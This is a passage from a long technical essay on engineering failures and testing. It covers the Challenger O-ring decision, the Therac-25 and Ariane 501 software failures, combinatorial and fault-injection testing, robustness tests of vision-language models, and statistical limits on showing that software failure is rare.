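The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), called the process behind these decisions the normalization of deviance. People get a result that the design did not predict, analyse it, find a reason to accept it and fly again. When the flight succeeds, they come to see the result as normal, and the next departure from the design's predictions looks smaller than it would have at the start. Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed their organisation's rules and did not knowingly gamble with lives. Investigators returned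 to the idea after the loss of the Shuttle Columbia in 2003.

NASA reviewed earlier O-ring anomalies before each launch, but later reviews often dismissed erosion that was "within the data base" of previous flights. Each new extreme therefore widened the range of damage that counted as acceptable. In February 1985, after the coldest launch so far, Thiokol concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page briefing that mentioned low temperature was cut to one page, with no mention of temperature, before it reached the top level of review.

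In December 1982, Marshall formally accepted that joint rotation could disable the secondary O-ring, and reclassified the joint as one whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle. NASA then waived its own requirement for a backup. The Commission found that managers at both organisations still treated the second ring as a backup. After the nozzle failure of April 1985, Mulloy imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for each of the six flights before Challenger's last.

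Feynman described the reasoning as "a kind of Russian roulette", in which each success made the next risk seem lower. A successful flight is some evidence of safety only for flights under similar conditions, so twenty-four successes in mild weather gave little information about a launch near freezing.

Vaughan's account explains the managers better than the engineers. Ray had objected since 1977. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned the company's vice president of engineering that a failure of the field joint could cost lives. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report on the slow progress of repairs with the word "HELP!" These people had not come to see the damage as normal, but they could not stop the flights.

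### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time. That evening, Thiokol's engineers in Utah held a teleconference with NASA staff in Alabama and Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the lowest temperature at any previous launch.

The engineers had two main pieces of evidence, which the Commission reconstructed from testimony. After the 53°F launch in January 1985, they had found soot behind the primary rings of two field joints, which meant that gas had blown past the rings before they sealed. The soot covered an 80-degree arc of the joint on one booster and a 110-degree arc on the other, and Boisjoly described it as black like coal. The engineers had also run a bench test of how well the rubber followed the metal, squeezing O-rings between metal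 plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when the test ended after ten minutes.

Someone pointed out that gas had also blown past the rings on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot from the colder flight was much worse, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA staff asked him to. NASA managers also cited two tests in which an O-ring had sealed at 30°F. Those tests used a full-size ring and groove, but not an actual joint.

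George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers left the call for half an hour, then came back and recommended launching. A contractor normally had to show that its hardware was ready, but Lund later testified that they had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, and could not.

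During the break Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued with Mulloy about what the motor's temperature limits meant. McDonald understood that Thiokol had to qualify the motor from 40 to 90°F. Mulloy said the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine" because the propellant was so massive and insulated so well that the motor could sit in extreme cold for hours while the average changed by only a few degrees. On launch day, the propellant averaged 57°F and the coldest part of the joint was near 28°F.

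By Mulloy's reading, the launch was comfortably within the motor's written envelope. That envelope specified a temperature, but not for the part most sensitive to cold.

### Damage at every temperature

The discussion that night concentrated on flights with damaged O-rings. These had launched at temperatures from 53 to 75°F with no obvious pattern, which seemed to support the view that temperature hardly mattered. The Commission plotted these flights both alone and with all the undamaged flights. The second plot showed that only three of 20 flights at 66°F or above had suffered heat damage to a field joint, compared with all four flights at 63°F or below.

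The 20 warmer flights evidently include the fourth Shuttle mission, whose boosters sank before anyone could inspect them, so it is more accurate to say that three of 19 showed damage. If temperature had no effect, the chance that the four coldest of the 23 inspected flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be 35 in 8,855, or about one in 250. This figure overstates the evidence a little, because the Commission chose the dividing line after seeing the results.

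Leaving out the undamaged flights removed the information needed for the most important comparison, between the share of warm launches that caused damage and the share of cold ones. In a list of only damaged flights, damage at 75°F looks as common as damage at 53°F.

### The regression of Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley

In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley asked what a proper analysis could have predicted before the launch. They used data from the 23 flights with recovered boosters. Each flight had six field joints, three on each booster, and nine of the 138 joints showed damage.

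Suppose that every joint on a flight has the same probability p of damage, and that the joints behave independently. Logistic regression assumes that the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), changes in a straight line with temperature. With t in degrees Fahrenheit, the line that makes the observed pattern of damage most probable is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156t.

Each degree of cooling therefore multiplies the odds of damage by about 1.12. Solving for p gives these estimates:

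| Joint temperature | Estimated chance of damage to one joint | Expected damaged joints out of six |
|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 14% | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 26% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 4.9 |

The paper used 31°F as Challenger's joint temperature, slightly above the estimate for the coldest point. Damage alone did not destroy a Shuttle, so the three statisticians multiplied the chance of damage by the chances that gas would get past the primary ring, damage the secondary ring and escape. They put the probability of a catastrophic joint failure at 13% or more at 31°F, against about 2% at 60°F. Waiting for a 60°F day would have cut the risk by a factor of about six, although even 2% is a high risk for a vehicle with people on board.

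The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size at 31°F. Earlier launches spanned only 28 degrees, from 53 to 81°F, and 31°F is 22 degrees below the coldest of them. The usual approximate 95% interval for the chance of damage to one joint is 7% to 26% at 60°F, but 16% to 99% at 31°F. Even that wide interval assumes that the logistic curve still holds below 53°F.

The estimate also depends heavily on a single flight. Without the 53-degree launch, the estimate at 31°F falls to about 66%, the interval widens to between 2% and 99%, and the temperature effect is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. The way people count damage matters too. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* identifies a discrepancy between two published versions of the data. One popular teaching version lists five damaged rings on the 53-degree flight instead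 of two damaged joints, which raises the estimate at 31°F to 99%.

The launch at 75°F damaged two joints, although the fitted model gave only about a 1% chance of that at that temperature. Joints on one flight share weather, assembly crews and putty, so they may not fail independently. Dalal and his colleagues therefore also fitted a model that used only whether each flight had any damage. This model doesn't assume that joints fail independently, and it also showed strong evidence of a temperature effect.

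Leak-check pressure is a rival explanation for the damage. Junker (1998), in teaching notes on this regression, points out that the test pressure rose over the years and could have caused more failures. NASA had raised it from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch to ensure the putty was not hiding a leaking ring. The higher pressure blew more holes in the putty, and the holes let hot gas reach the rubber. The check thus altered the joint it was testing, as the overpressure test had altered the Comet fuselage. The share of flights with damaged nozzle joints rose from 12% at the lowest pressure to 88% at the highest. For field joints the Commission gives a rise from 14% to 56%, though its own list of damaged joints includes only six of the 15 flights at the highest pressure, or 40%.

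All four of the coldest flights had the 200-pound check, so the two explanations overlap. Looking only at the 15 flights with that check partly separates them. The four coldest all had damage, compared with two of the other 11. If temperature did not matter, the chance that the four coldest would all be among the six damaged flights is one in 91. Adding pressure to the regression lowers the estimate at 31°F only from 82% to 76%, and the paper found too little evidence of a pressure effect to keep it in the model. Pressure probably contributed to the damage, given how it acted on the putty, but it does not account for the temperature pattern.

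### Could the engineers have shown the danger?

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's engineers had reached the right conclusion but presented it badly. They scattered the evidence across 13 charts, none of which plotted damage against temperature for every flight. Tufte drew that plot, using an index of damage and extending the temperature axis to include the forecast for the launch. The forecast was far colder than any previous flight, and the plot shows damage rising as the temperature falls.

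Wade Robison, Roger Boisjoly and two colleagues replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). Boisjoly was defending his own conduct, but the objections can be checked. They said the engineers did not have, that evening, the O-ring temperatures for all the earlier flights. They also said Tufte's horizontal axis mixed past O-ring temperatures with the forecast air temperature. His damage index combined erosion with blow-by, the escape of gas past a ring that has not sealed, although the engineers were worried specifically about blow-by.

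The last objection is the strongest. The Commission's table lists blow-by at field joints on only two earlier flights, one at 53°F and the other at 75°F. A plot of blow-by alone would have had one point near each end of the temperature range and would have persuaded nobody. The engineers' case depended on how much soot each flight had produced and on bench tests of cold rubber, and a count of damaged joints includes neither.

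Tufte is still right that a complete record would have strengthened the engineers' case, since erosion also showed that hot gas was reaching the rings. Thiokol and NASA had a year after the 53-degree launch to compile one. The Commission found that neither did, and blamed this for leaving them unprepared to judge a colder launch. It seems unfair to expect a few engineers to have done that work in an evening.

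Lund originally recommended staying within the temperatures at which the Shuttle had already flown, which did not require estimating a probability of failure. Mulloy objected that this would create a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the old rules. A programme has to go beyond its experience to make progress, but flight-test engineers do so in small steps. This launch went 25 degrees below the previous limit in one step, with a crew on board.

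### Testing the seals after the accident

Engineers could not determine from statistics on warmer flights whether the seals would work near freezing, but laboratory tests could provide better evidence. After the accident, engineers built small test rigs that reproduced the joint's opening and the pressure rise at ignition. They varied the temperature and the initial gap between the tang and clevis.

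With an initial gap of 0.004 inches, the average in the joint that failed, the rings did not seal at 25°F. They were marginal at 40 and 50°F, and began to seal consistently without gas escaping at 55°F. With a gap of 0.010 inches, the rings sealed in all four tests at 25°F, after a little gas got past. With a gap of 0.020 inches, they sealed in most tests even at 25°F.

A tighter joint sealed less well because a narrow gap squashes the ring until it fills its groove and touches three of the groove's walls. This leaves no space for gas to get behind the ring and push it into place. As the joint opens, warm rubber springs back and lets the gas in, but cold rubber stays flat. NASA's accident analysis team (1986) judged that getting pressure onto the forward face of the ring was the most important factor in sealing.

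Thiokol had fitted metal shims to tighten the joint and squeeze the rings harder, and later moved to thicker shims and larger rings. These changes were meant to stop the gap from opening too far, a danger engineers had identified in 1977. The later results suggest that the extra squeeze also made the seal more vulnerable to cold. Nobody could have discovered this by varying only temperature or only gap while keeping the other at a favourable value.

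Putty could make matters worse by holding back the pressure until the gap had opened. In one test, putty that had spent ten hours in humid air delayed the pressure by 0.53 seconds at 75°F, while similar putty at 20°F delayed it by 1.9 seconds. When engineers tested the rings under the cold, tight conditions of several of Challenger's joints, the rings failed to seal with simulated delays of only 0.25 to 0.5 seconds.

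Ice in the joint may also have contributed. About seven inches of rain had fallen on Challenger during its weeks on the launch pad, and workers had found water in the joints of an earlier Shuttle after less rain. In NASA's tests at 25°F, ice behind the secondary ring could push it out of position and stop it from sealing under conditions in which it had sealed without ice.

All six field joints were cold, and NASA's booster investigators noted that all six opened under pressure, so cold alone does not explain why one particular joint leaked. The joint that failed had the most severe mismatch between its segments during assembly, with the tightest fit near where the leak began. A strut connecting the booster to the fuel tank was also near that spot, and its load could widen the gap there by a further 10 to 21%. The investigators could not establish whether the tight fit lasted through the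 seven weeks between assembly and launch.

These tests support the warning about cold more directly than the regression does, because they were run on the seals at the temperature in question. But the rigs were small, squeezed the ring evenly all the way round, and could not reproduce the uneven gap of a real joint. The Commission acknowledged considerable uncertainty in applying some of the results to a full-size motor.

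### The redesigned motor

The Commission recommended that NASA test a new joint over the full range of operating conditions, including temperature, in a configuration as close as possible to a real launch. The new design gave the tang an extra lip that gripped the inner leg of the clevis and limited how far the joint could open. It also added a third O-ring and replaced the putty with insulation that pressed together to form a seal. Electric heaters kept the field joints at 75°F or more before launch.

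Engineers then tested the joint with deliberate faults. They built short motors from full-diameter segments, which reproduced the pressures and movements of ignition without the cost of a complete firing. In some of them, they cut channels through the insulation or damaged a seal so that hot gas reached O-rings it should never touch in flight. An undamaged joint could pass every test without using its backup seals, so engineers needed these flaws to test the redundancy that managers had previously taken for granted. In August 1988, the month before Shuttle flights resumed, Thiokol fired a full-size motor with similar flaws, and its joints held.

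Thiokol also built a new test stand that could push sideways on the motor to imitate the loads from the fuel tank. The Commission had asked NASA to consider firing motors upright, but NASA kept them horizontal because it judged that position more demanding for the joints. Engineers fired full-size motors after warming or chilling them towards the ends of the 40 to 90°F range. The cold firing came in January 1989, after the Shuttle had already flown twice with the new boosters. By then the joints had heaters, and NASA would no longer launch with cold joints.

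## Software and rare combinations of inputs, 1985 to 2004

A steel beam that holds 150 tonnes undamaged will also hold 100 tonnes in the same place, so one severe test covers every milder load of the same kind. This rule sometimes fails for hardware, as it did with Challenger's joint, where a narrower gap sealed less well in the cold, but it holds often enough for engineers to rely on overload tests. They cannot rely on the same rule for software, because a mistake on one path through a program may not affect the others.

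*Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a program that fails only when pressure is below 10 and volume is above 300. At a volume of 500, the program works at a pressure of 50 but fails at 5, which would be the gentler condition for a boiler. Tests at pressures of 50, 30 and 11 would show no sign of the fault, because the program does not gradually weaken as the pressure approaches 10. NIST (2016) contrasts this with physical experiments, in which interacting variables typically raise or lower a measured output.

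Design margin is therefore hard to define for a program. Engineers can measure how far an input is from a known limit, but that distance does not protect against a fault they have not found. Spare copies also help less than they do with hardware. A second pump can take over when the first wears out, but two identical programs with the same inputs will usually fail together.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes two of these accidents at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, where staff had treated more than 500 patients with the machine over two years before the first overdose.

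In March 1986 an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays, noticed that she needed "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected the entry. The screen showed "beam ready". The patient should have received 180 rads, but the dose was later estimated from simulations at 16,500 to 25,000 rads. He died five months after the treatment. In April she made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

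After an operator entered a prescription, the machine took about eight seconds to set its bending magnets. The program checked for edits only during the first of several short delays in that period. If the operator switched from X-rays to electrons after that, one part of the program moved the turntable to the electron position while another kept the X-ray beam settings. The software apparently didn't check that the two matched.

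AECL engineers tested the machine for a day after the first Tyler accident and could not reproduce the fault. After the second, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator and found that the fault depended on editing speed. He had to practice before he could type fast enough to trigger it at will. The same corrections typed slowly caused no fault, so a test that specified only the values and their order could have passed every time.

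An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same bug. When new students at the University of Chicago edited prescriptions in unusual ways, the machine blew fuses, but independent protective circuits kept the beam off.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course about 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to software that the rocket did not need in flight.

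Two inertial reference systems, one active and one running as a standby, measured the rocket's attitude and movement and sent the results to its main computer. Their hardware and software were identical, and the software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. It included a routine for aligning the measuring platform before launch, which kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, keeping the routine running let controllers restart a countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this feature, but engineers kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

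The routine calculated the horizontal bias, a quantity related to horizontal velocity, as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded the limit and the conversion failed.

The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit stopped first, and the active unit stopped about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then transmitted diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their extreme positions to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, and the force of the air pulled the boosters from the main stage, which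 triggered the self-destruct system.

Shutting down would have been sensible after a random hardware fault, because the standby unit would probably have been healthy. The Board found that Ariane's engineers had concentrated on such faults and had treated software as correct until someone showed otherwise. It recommended assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct.

The engineers had known that conversions could fail and had identified seven variables at risk. They protected four, to keep the computer's workload within 80% of its capacity, and reasoned that the other three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. This reasoning was sound for horizontal bias on Ariane 4, but the margin depended on that rocket's flight path and disappeared when engineers put the same code on the faster Ariane 5. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's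 trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables.

Testers had subjected the inertial units to environmental conditions more severe than Ariane 5 would produce, but they had not tested a unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. They could have done so by placing a unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. According to the Board, this test would have revealed the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the flight's actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

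Engineers had also simulated complete flights many times, including flights with degraded trajectories and failed equipment. But in 1992 they had decided to replace the real inertial units in these simulations with software models. The models represented how the units were supposed to work, so they would not contain an overflow that the units' makers had overlooked. The engineers had argued that the units would already have passed their own qualification tests, that the test electronics could not supply precise enough signals, and that only a model could simulate a failed unit. The Board considered these arguments technically valid, but thought it better to sacrifice some precision and test the real units within the whole system.

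The velocity that caused the failure was nominal for Ariane 5. A single realistic simulation of an ordinary flight would have revealed the fault, without extreme values or rare combinations of inputs. The velocity was extreme only relative to an assumption that engineers had left out of the unit's specification. The Board therefore recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the flight software about the values it receives, and check the range of every internal variable.

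### Boundary-value testing and fault injection

Testers often look for this kind of mistake with boundary-value testing, which uses inputs at a limit, just inside it and just outside it. Programmers easily write "less than" where they mean "less than or equal to", and the error shows only at the limit itself. For Ariane's conversion, the important values would have been 32,767, the largest that fits into the integer, and 32,768.

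A common version of the method tests each variable at its minimum, just above it, just below its maximum and at its maximum, while the others stay at ordinary values. With one more test with every variable at an ordinary value, n variables need 4n + 1 tests, or 41 for ten variables. Adding a value just outside each limit raises the total to 6n + 1, or 61.

The tester has to know where the limits are. The horizontal bias was an internal variable, and the inertial unit's specification did not state the restrictions that came from how programmers had written the code. Testing one variable at a time also misses faults that depend on a combination of values. Suppose that ordinary values in Kuhn's example are a pressure of 50 and a volume of 200. Lowering only the pressure to zero leaves the volume too low to trigger the fault, and raising only the volume to 500 leaves the pressure too high.

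Fault injection creates faults deliberately, so the tester does not need to find the inputs that would cause them. In the Therac-25, for example, a tester could have forced the turntable into the electron position with the beam set for X-rays. This would have revealed the missing check even to a tester who did not know that fast typing could produce the same mismatch.

On Ariane, a boundary test of one inertial unit could have found the overflow, but it would not have shown that the main computer would steer by diagnostic data. Injecting an error into both units during a simulated flight could have revealed the steering problem, but it would not have shown that a normal trajectory would cause the error. Injecting the error into only one unit would have been falsely reassuring, because the standby unit would have taken over.

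The type of fault a test injects also matters. NASA (2023) examined 55 major aerospace software failures and found that software was much more likely to produce wrong output than to stop producing output, and that rebooting did not clear the problem. A test that only switches off a component therefore imitates the less common type of failure. NASA also attributed 40% of the errors to missing code. Fault injection can reveal a missing error handler, whereas tests based on the existing code have no handler to exercise.

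### Covering many combinations with few tests

Neither method searches systematically for combinations of inputs. Combinatorial testing does, by making each test cover many combinations at once. A failure that appears only when t particular settings occur together is a t-way interaction. Three on/off switches have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to cover every pair of settings:

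| Test | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On |
| 4 | On | On | Off |

Any two columns contain all four combinations: off–off, off–on, on–off and on–on. A table with this property is called a covering array. No row in this one has all three switches on, so these tests would miss a fault that occurs only when all three are on.

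The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of settings. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei use the example of a word processor with ten text effects, such as bold and underline, each either on or off. Testing every combination would take 1,024 tests. There are 120 ways to choose three effects and eight ways to set each three, which makes 960 three-way combinations. Each test covers 120 of these, one for each group of three. Covering all 960 therefore takes at least eight tests, and the guide gives an array that does it in 13.

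Those 13 tests cannot cover every four-way interaction. Ten effects have 3,360 four-way settings, and each test covers 210 of them, so 13 tests cover at most 2,730. At least 630, or about 19%, remain untested.

For n inputs with v possible values each, the number of tests needed to cover all t-way settings grows roughly as vᵗ log n. To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose that a tester fills in every test at random. Any particular t-way setting appears in a given test with probability 1/vᵗ, so the chance that N tests all miss it is (1 − 1/vᵗ)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−N/vᵗ). If C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t inputs from n, there are C(n, t)·vᵗ settings to cover. The expected number that the tests miss is therefore at most

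C(n, t)·vᵗ·e^(−N/vᵗ).

This average falls below one when N exceeds vᵗ ln(C(n, t)·vᵗ), which means that at least one set of N tests misses no combination. Since C(n, t) is never larger than nᵗ, its logarithm grows no faster than t log n. For the ten text effects, an array of 55 tests is therefore guaranteed to exist, and careful construction reduces that to 13.

Adding inputs therefore requires relatively few extra tests. Going from ten switches to 100 roughly doubles the number of tests for a given t, while the number of possible combinations rises from about a thousand to about 10³⁰. Higher-order interactions and extra values increase the number of tests more. Each increase of one in t multiplies it by about v, and three-way testing takes about eight times as many tests when every input has four values instead of two. For 20 inputs with ten values each, covering all four-way settings takes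 perhaps 20,000 tests.

NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* describes how to calculate the share of t-way settings that any existing set of tests covers, even if testers didn't build the set to cover them. The measure can also apply to a vehicle's operational design domain.

### How many factors real failures involve

The right value of t depends on how many conditions real failures require. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined 329 error reports from the development of a large scientific database at NASA. They classified each failure by the number of conditions needed to trigger it. If a microwave oven failed only when the power was set to "High" and the timer to 20 minutes, that would be a two-factor failure.

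They compared the database with earlier results for recalled medical devices, the Mozilla web browser and the Apache web server. The 2010 guide added figures for network security software. The table shows the share of failures that took at most the given number of factors to trigger.

| Factors | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
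| 2 | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 5 | 100% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

No failure needed more than six factors to trigger it. But testing all pairs, the most common form of combinatorial testing, would have exposed nearly all the medical-device failures and only 62% of those in network security. In the planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, tests of all pairs found more than 80% of the bugs that affected whether the program could find a plan or whether the plan was correct, but only about half of those in its engine and interfaces.

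The structure of programs offers a partial explanation. The guide reports that, of 7,685 decision points in the software of five airborne systems, 74% depended on a single variable and 94% on no more than two. Failures in the browser, the server and the network security software tended to involve more factors than these decisions did. One reason may be that programmers nest decisions, as in the example with pressure and volume.

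A failure that depends on few factors can still be hard to find. Kuhn and his two co-authors count Ariane 501 as a one-factor failure, because it required only one operating condition, a higher horizontal velocity than on earlier rockets. A tester who built a covering array from Ariane 4's velocities could have covered every combination of those values without finding the failure.

### The limits of covering arrays

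Inputs such as velocity and pressure are continuous, but a covering array needs a short list of values for each input. Testers therefore divide each range into classes and assume that the program treats every value in a class alike. If they test pressure only at 20, 50 and 80, they will miss a fault that occurs only when pressure is below 10, however many combinations they test. Boundary-value testing helps by suggesting where one class should end and the next begin.

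Ordinary covering arrays also leave out the order and timing of events, and Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may be less effective for real-time software. The 2010 guide describes arrays that cover different orders of events. Even these might not have exposed the Therac-25's fault, which depended on how many seconds passed between keystrokes.

The data come from failures that people noticed, reported and described well enough to classify. Of 342 recalls of medical devices with software, only 109 had enough detail. *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn's study of the recalls, covered only failures that caused no death or injury, which excludes accidents like those in Tyler. A failure that needs seven conditions will usually be rare, and whoever sees it may be unable to identify the conditions, so the table could understate how often complex interactions occur.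 When a browser or server report did not make clear whether a condition was necessary, the researchers counted it, which biases the table in the other direction.

Comparisons with exhaustive testing avoid the reporting problem, but they are possible only for programs with few enough inputs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* cites several studies in which tests covering all four-way to six-way combinations of input settings found every fault that exhaustive testing found. It adds that such coverage does not guarantee finding all defects. Coverage also does not measure how often a program will fail in use. Measuring that requires tests that represent the conditions of use.

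Testers also need to know the correct output for each test. A computer can easily generate 20,000 tests, but working out 20,000 correct answers by hand may be impossible. The simplest solution is to look only for crashes, but this would miss a program that runs normally and gives a wrong answer. Programmers can also write assertions into the code, which are conditions that must always be true, such as agreement between a radiotherapy machine's turntable and its beam settings. In one application to smart cards, testers who combined assertions with combinatorial tests found 80% to 90% of errors. Testers can also get full answers from a separate mathematical model of the system, if the model is right.

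### Combinations in machine learning

Combinations of inputs can also make machine-learning models fail, even though these models have no decision points that a tester can read in the code. In *M3-Test*, Wan and Wang (2026) tested four small models, with up to about 8 billion parameters, that answer questions about pictures. For each of 1,500 questions, they distorted the picture in five ways and the wording in five ways, at four strengths each, which gave 400 combinations per question. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL correctly answered "Black" when only the picture was slightly blurred and when only the question contained misread characters, but answered "Brown" when both distortions were present.

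Two of the models were versions of Qwen. Of the questions that these models answered correctly both without distortion and with each distortion alone, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination of distortions. But fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests of combinations failed, so an average score would not have shown how many questions were vulnerable.

Wan and Wang also tried the software equivalent of an overload test, running each question through all 25 combinations at maximum strength. Of the questions that passed, 11% to 14% still failed at some other combination of strengths. The difference in strength only partly explains these failures, because a stronger text distortion could also change different letters from a weaker one. Random variation in the models' answers explains little, since about 90% of the combined failures recurred when they ran them again.

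They then compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests for each question. Random selection found about 43% of the vulnerable questions for the Qwen models, and covering arrays for all pairs found 53% to 57%. Starting with the strongest distortions found 65% to 68%, and ordering tests by other models' past failures found about 80%. The arrays covered every pair of distortion types and strengths, but many failures were four-way interactions that depended on a particular picture distortion, a particular text distortion and the strength of each.

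*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) predicts the effects of complex combinations of distortions from those of simpler ones. If distortions acted independently, their effects on accuracy would multiply, so three that individually reduced it to 90%, 80% and 70% would together reduce it to about 50%. Because distortions often interact, testers measure accuracy under each one alone and under every pair, then train a statistical model to predict the rest. With three distortions at six levels each, including zero, testers run 91 of the 216 combinations and predict the other 125.

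Across five image and language tasks, the predictions for groups of combinations had an aggregate error below 7%, and the method needed 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test. When all three distortions were at the upper levels, the largest error was about 11 percentage points. Such estimates can show where average accuracy drops sharply, but they are too coarse to detect failures as rare as those Wan and Wang found in fewer than 0.6% of combined tests.

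## How much testing shows that a failure is rare, 1991 to 2026

Testing with a covering array can show that a program fails, but not how often. To estimate a failure rate, engineers draw test conditions at random from real use, so that each condition is as likely to appear in testing as in service, and count the failures. With a very reliable system the count is usually zero, and the engineers have to work out how low a failure rate they can infer from tests with no failures.

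### The 3/n bound

Suppose that a system fails each test with an unknown probability p, and that the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p, and all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual standard is to rule out any value of p that would have made a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

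p ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 tests without a failure, the system could still fail about once in 333 uses. One failure in n tests raises the 95% upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/n. The rule applies to any repeated trial, such as an hour of flight, a mile of driving or a query to a language model. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system's failure rate is below the bound, because calculating that would require a belief about the rate from before the tests.

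The best-known target in aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 airliners meeting this target would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years. The target is not excessive, because an airliner has many critical systems. But by the 3/n rule, demonstrating it takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340 years for a thousand units running day and night.

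The target formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers treated every other risk numerically.

### The two papers of 1993

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli looked for a way to avoid these testing times in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and found none. They had made an earlier version of the argument in 1991. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114,000 years to occur.

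One possible shortcut was a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the fall in a program's failure rate as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six stages of debugging. A flight control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. According to the fitted curve, the experimental program would reach that level after 23 bugs were removed, but the last of them would take about 340,000 years to appear. Even for a slower system, with one input a minute and tests run 1,000 times faster than real time, finding the last bug would take between 19 and 66 years in the six programs examined.

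Another shortcut was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the output that most versions agreed on. If two versions each fail on one input in 100,000, and do so independently, both fail together on one in 10 billion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm independence at such low rates without the same impossible amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini added that versions should be expected to fail together because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each version fails on one hard input in 1,000 and on no easy ones. Each still fails on one input in 100,000 overall, but both fail together on one in 100 million, 100 times as often as if their failures were independent.

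Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about testing by a Bayesian argument, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it. For an observer who starts with almost no information, the chance that a program will survive another t hours, after t₀ hours without failure, is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours has an even chance of running 1,000 more without failing. To conclude from a 1,000-hour test that a program has an even chance of lasting a million hours, an observer practically has to believe it before the test starts.

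They also showed that debugging quickly yields diminishing returns. Between the 40th and the 130th failure of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so the remaining faults cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

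Neither paper denied that very reliable software can exist. Littlewood and Strigini mentioned American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. They claimed that nobody could know a product was this reliable until it had been in service for a very long time. Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, still considered it impossible to demonstrate such reliability soundly before operation.

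### Confidence from outside the tests

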